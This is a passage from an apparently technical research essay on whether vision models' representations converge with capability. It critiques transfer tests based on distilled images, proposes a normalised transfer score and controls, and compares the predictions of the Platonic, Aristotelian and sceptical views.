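*Geodesics of learned representations* (2015) describes a related limit on tests in which people try to tell synthesised images apart. If people can see a difference between images that the model represents identically, the model is discarding information it should keep. If they can't, the model may still be keeping information it should discard. A transfer test is even weaker because a failure is also ambiguous. Poor transfer might mean that two models organise photographs differently, or only that they respond differently to strange images.

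### What the published test leaves out

According to Bangachev and colleagues, a central claim of the hypothesis is that models' representations become more similar as the models become more capable. The four backbones that Cazenavette and colleagues compared are all ViT-B models, so they can't show a trend with size, and their ImageNet-1k accuracies range only from 76.5% to 83.0%. Pairs with a higher average accuracy do transfer better, with a correlation of 0.76 over the six pairs in the nearest-neighbour results. But of the 24 ways to assign the four accuracies to the four models, three (including the correct one) fit at least this well, which gives a p-value of 0.13.

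The case for treating transfer as a measure of similarity also rests on its correlation with mutual k-NN, which Huh and colleagues used for their original evidence. As long as this correlation is the main support for transfer, transfer can't independently confirm results from mutual k-NN. To do that, it would need to predict something else, such as how well one model's embeddings of new photographs can be reconstructed from another's.

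The method itself has two further limits. First, distillation needs labelled classes, so it covers only the distinctions that people chose to label. Second, distilled images can for now test convergence only among models that accept images. This excludes text-only language models, although the hypothesis's boldest claim is that image and language models converge. Someone could describe each distilled image in words and train a probe on the descriptions, but the result would depend on what the describer recognised.

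### The closest study so far

The closest published experiment varies the networks' robustness instead of their capability. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the idea that networks trained to resist adversarial changes all become alike. It compared networks at up to five levels of robustness, using photographs and inverted images, which are metamers that start from a picture of another class instead of random noise.

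As robustness increased, networks agreed less often on the class of ordinary photographs but more often on the class of inverted images. A similar test with distilled images could therefore show models converging even as they agree less often on photographs.

The results also depended on the training dataset. Four measures of similarity on photographs rose with robustness for networks trained on ImageNet-1k, but only the Jaccard score, which compares nearest neighbours, rose significantly for those trained on ImageNet-100 or CIFAR-10. Klabunde and colleagues traced the differing predictions to the networks' last layers and found that retraining those layers made the predictions more alike. A transfer test always trains a new last layer, so it could miss differences that matter when people use the original networks.

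### A test of convergence

A better test would use models of several sizes from each of several families, and compare models only across families. The 17 vision transformers that Gröger and colleagues used, which come from five families, would give 230 transfers between families. Computing time is not a major obstacle, since Statistical Flow Matching (SFM) takes 18 minutes to distil ImageNet-100 with a base-size EVA-02, and distilling with 17 models of that size would take about five hours.

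Choosing the families is harder because the smaller DINO-v2 models were trained to imitate the largest one, and one of the five families consists of CLIP models with further training. Ideally, researchers would train every size from scratch and use different images for each family, since shared data could otherwise explain a rise in transfer.

The score should also remove what any photograph would achieve. One option is

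T(A→B) = (accuracy on B with A's images − r_B) / (accuracy on B with B's own images − r_B),

where r_B is B's accuracy with one random photograph per class. T is 0 if A's images are no better than random photographs, and 1 if they are as good as B's own. These are the values for the published linear-probe results on ImageNet-1k:

| Source model | On CLIP | On DINO-v2 | On EVA-02 | On MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
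| CLIP | – | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| DINO-v2 | 0.72 | – | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| EVA-02 | 0.76 | 0.63 | – | 0.53 |
| MoCo-v3 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.60 | – |

The correlation with mutual k-NN is 0.67 over the twelve transfers, compared with 0.83 when we divide by full-data accuracy instead. Some of the original correlation may therefore have come from what the target can learn from ordinary photographs. Large models may do so well with random photographs that distilled images can add little, so the test should include difficult datasets such as dog breeds.

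A second baseline would shuffle labels. If researchers assign the distilled images to the wrong classes before training B's probe, accuracy on ImageNet-100 should fall to about 1%. A higher figure would suggest an error in the procedure. Shuffling the labels of the real photographs before distillation could be more interesting. Each synthetic image would then represent an arbitrary group of photographs, and B's probe would have to sort those same photographs into their groups. Success would show that the models share structure that isn't in the labels. A linear probe with 768 inputs can often fit arbitrary groups of a few hundred photographs, but it is unknown whether it can do so when trained on only one synthetic image per group.

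Distillation also has to work about equally well for every source model. In an appendix, Cazenavette and colleagues report that a probe on MoCo-v3 reaches only 31.6% accuracy on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, when trained on images distilled from MoCo-v3, compared with 78.3% when trained on the full dataset. For DINO-v2, the figures are 83.7% and 92.7%. If MoCo-v3's food images transferred badly to other models, that would be weak evidence about the models' similarity, because the images work poorly even on MoCo-v3. Researchers could stop each distillation run at the same share of full-data accuracy, or use more images per class for weaker sources. They shouldn't also remove the effect of the backbone's capability, because the hypothesis predicts that effect.

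However, distilled images that give equal accuracy on the source don't necessarily transfer equally well. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* compared four ways of distilling ImageNet-100 with DINO-v2. KIP and FRePo are older methods adapted to frozen backbones.

| Method | Accuracy on DINO-v2 | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| KIP | 84.5% | 43.8% |
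| FRePo | 86.3% | 46.7% |
| CLP-DD with squared error | 88.3% | 37.5% |
| CLP-DD | 89.2% | 50.9% |

The method with the second-best source accuracy transfers worst. Transfer accuracy can vary even more for a single pair of models. Images distilled with CLIP reach 41.8% on MoCo-v3 using LGM with one augmented copy, 61.6% using LGM with ten copies, and 72.0% using SFM with ten copies. A trend with capability should therefore appear under several methods, with repeated runs for each. It should also appear on several datasets, since *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that similarities between models on one dataset don't carry over uniformly to another.

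Finally, the analysis should treat models, not transfers, as the independent units. Even 230 transfers come from only 17 models, or fewer if related models count as one.

### What each view predicts

The three main views of convergence imply different results for distilled images, although their proponents haven't published predictions for them. The sceptical view here is that shared data, model lineage and choices of measurement explain the apparent convergence. Besides transfer, the table includes the error that remains on new photographs after rotating and rescaling one model's embeddings to fit another's.

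| As models become more capable | Platonic | Aristotelian | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between unrelated families | Rises under every method | Probably rises, but may level off | Doesn't rise consistently |
| Shared neighbours among photographs | Rise | Rise | No rise after controls |
| Error of the fitted rotation | Falls towards zero | Can remain large | Doesn't fall consistently |

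The Aristotelian prediction for transfer is uncertain because distilled images often lie at the edge of their class or outside it, and models that share only local neighbourhoods might disagree about such distant points. But if two models ranked all distances in the same order, for distilled images as well as photographs, each test photograph would have the same nearest distilled image in both, so nearest-neighbour accuracy would be identical even if the distances were very different. Transfer alone therefore can't distinguish the Platonic view from an Aristotelian view that extends beyond close neighbours, but the fitted rotation can.

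Transfer could also rise without convergence, because more capable models might produce more natural-looking distilled images, which any good backbone can use. This explanation would be much less convincing if the rotation error on photographs also fell. If transfer stayed flat, defenders could reply that the hypothesis concerns how models represent the world, and that distilled images aren't part of the world. That reply would be reasonable if the models' embeddings of photographs clearly converged, but not if those showed no convergence either.
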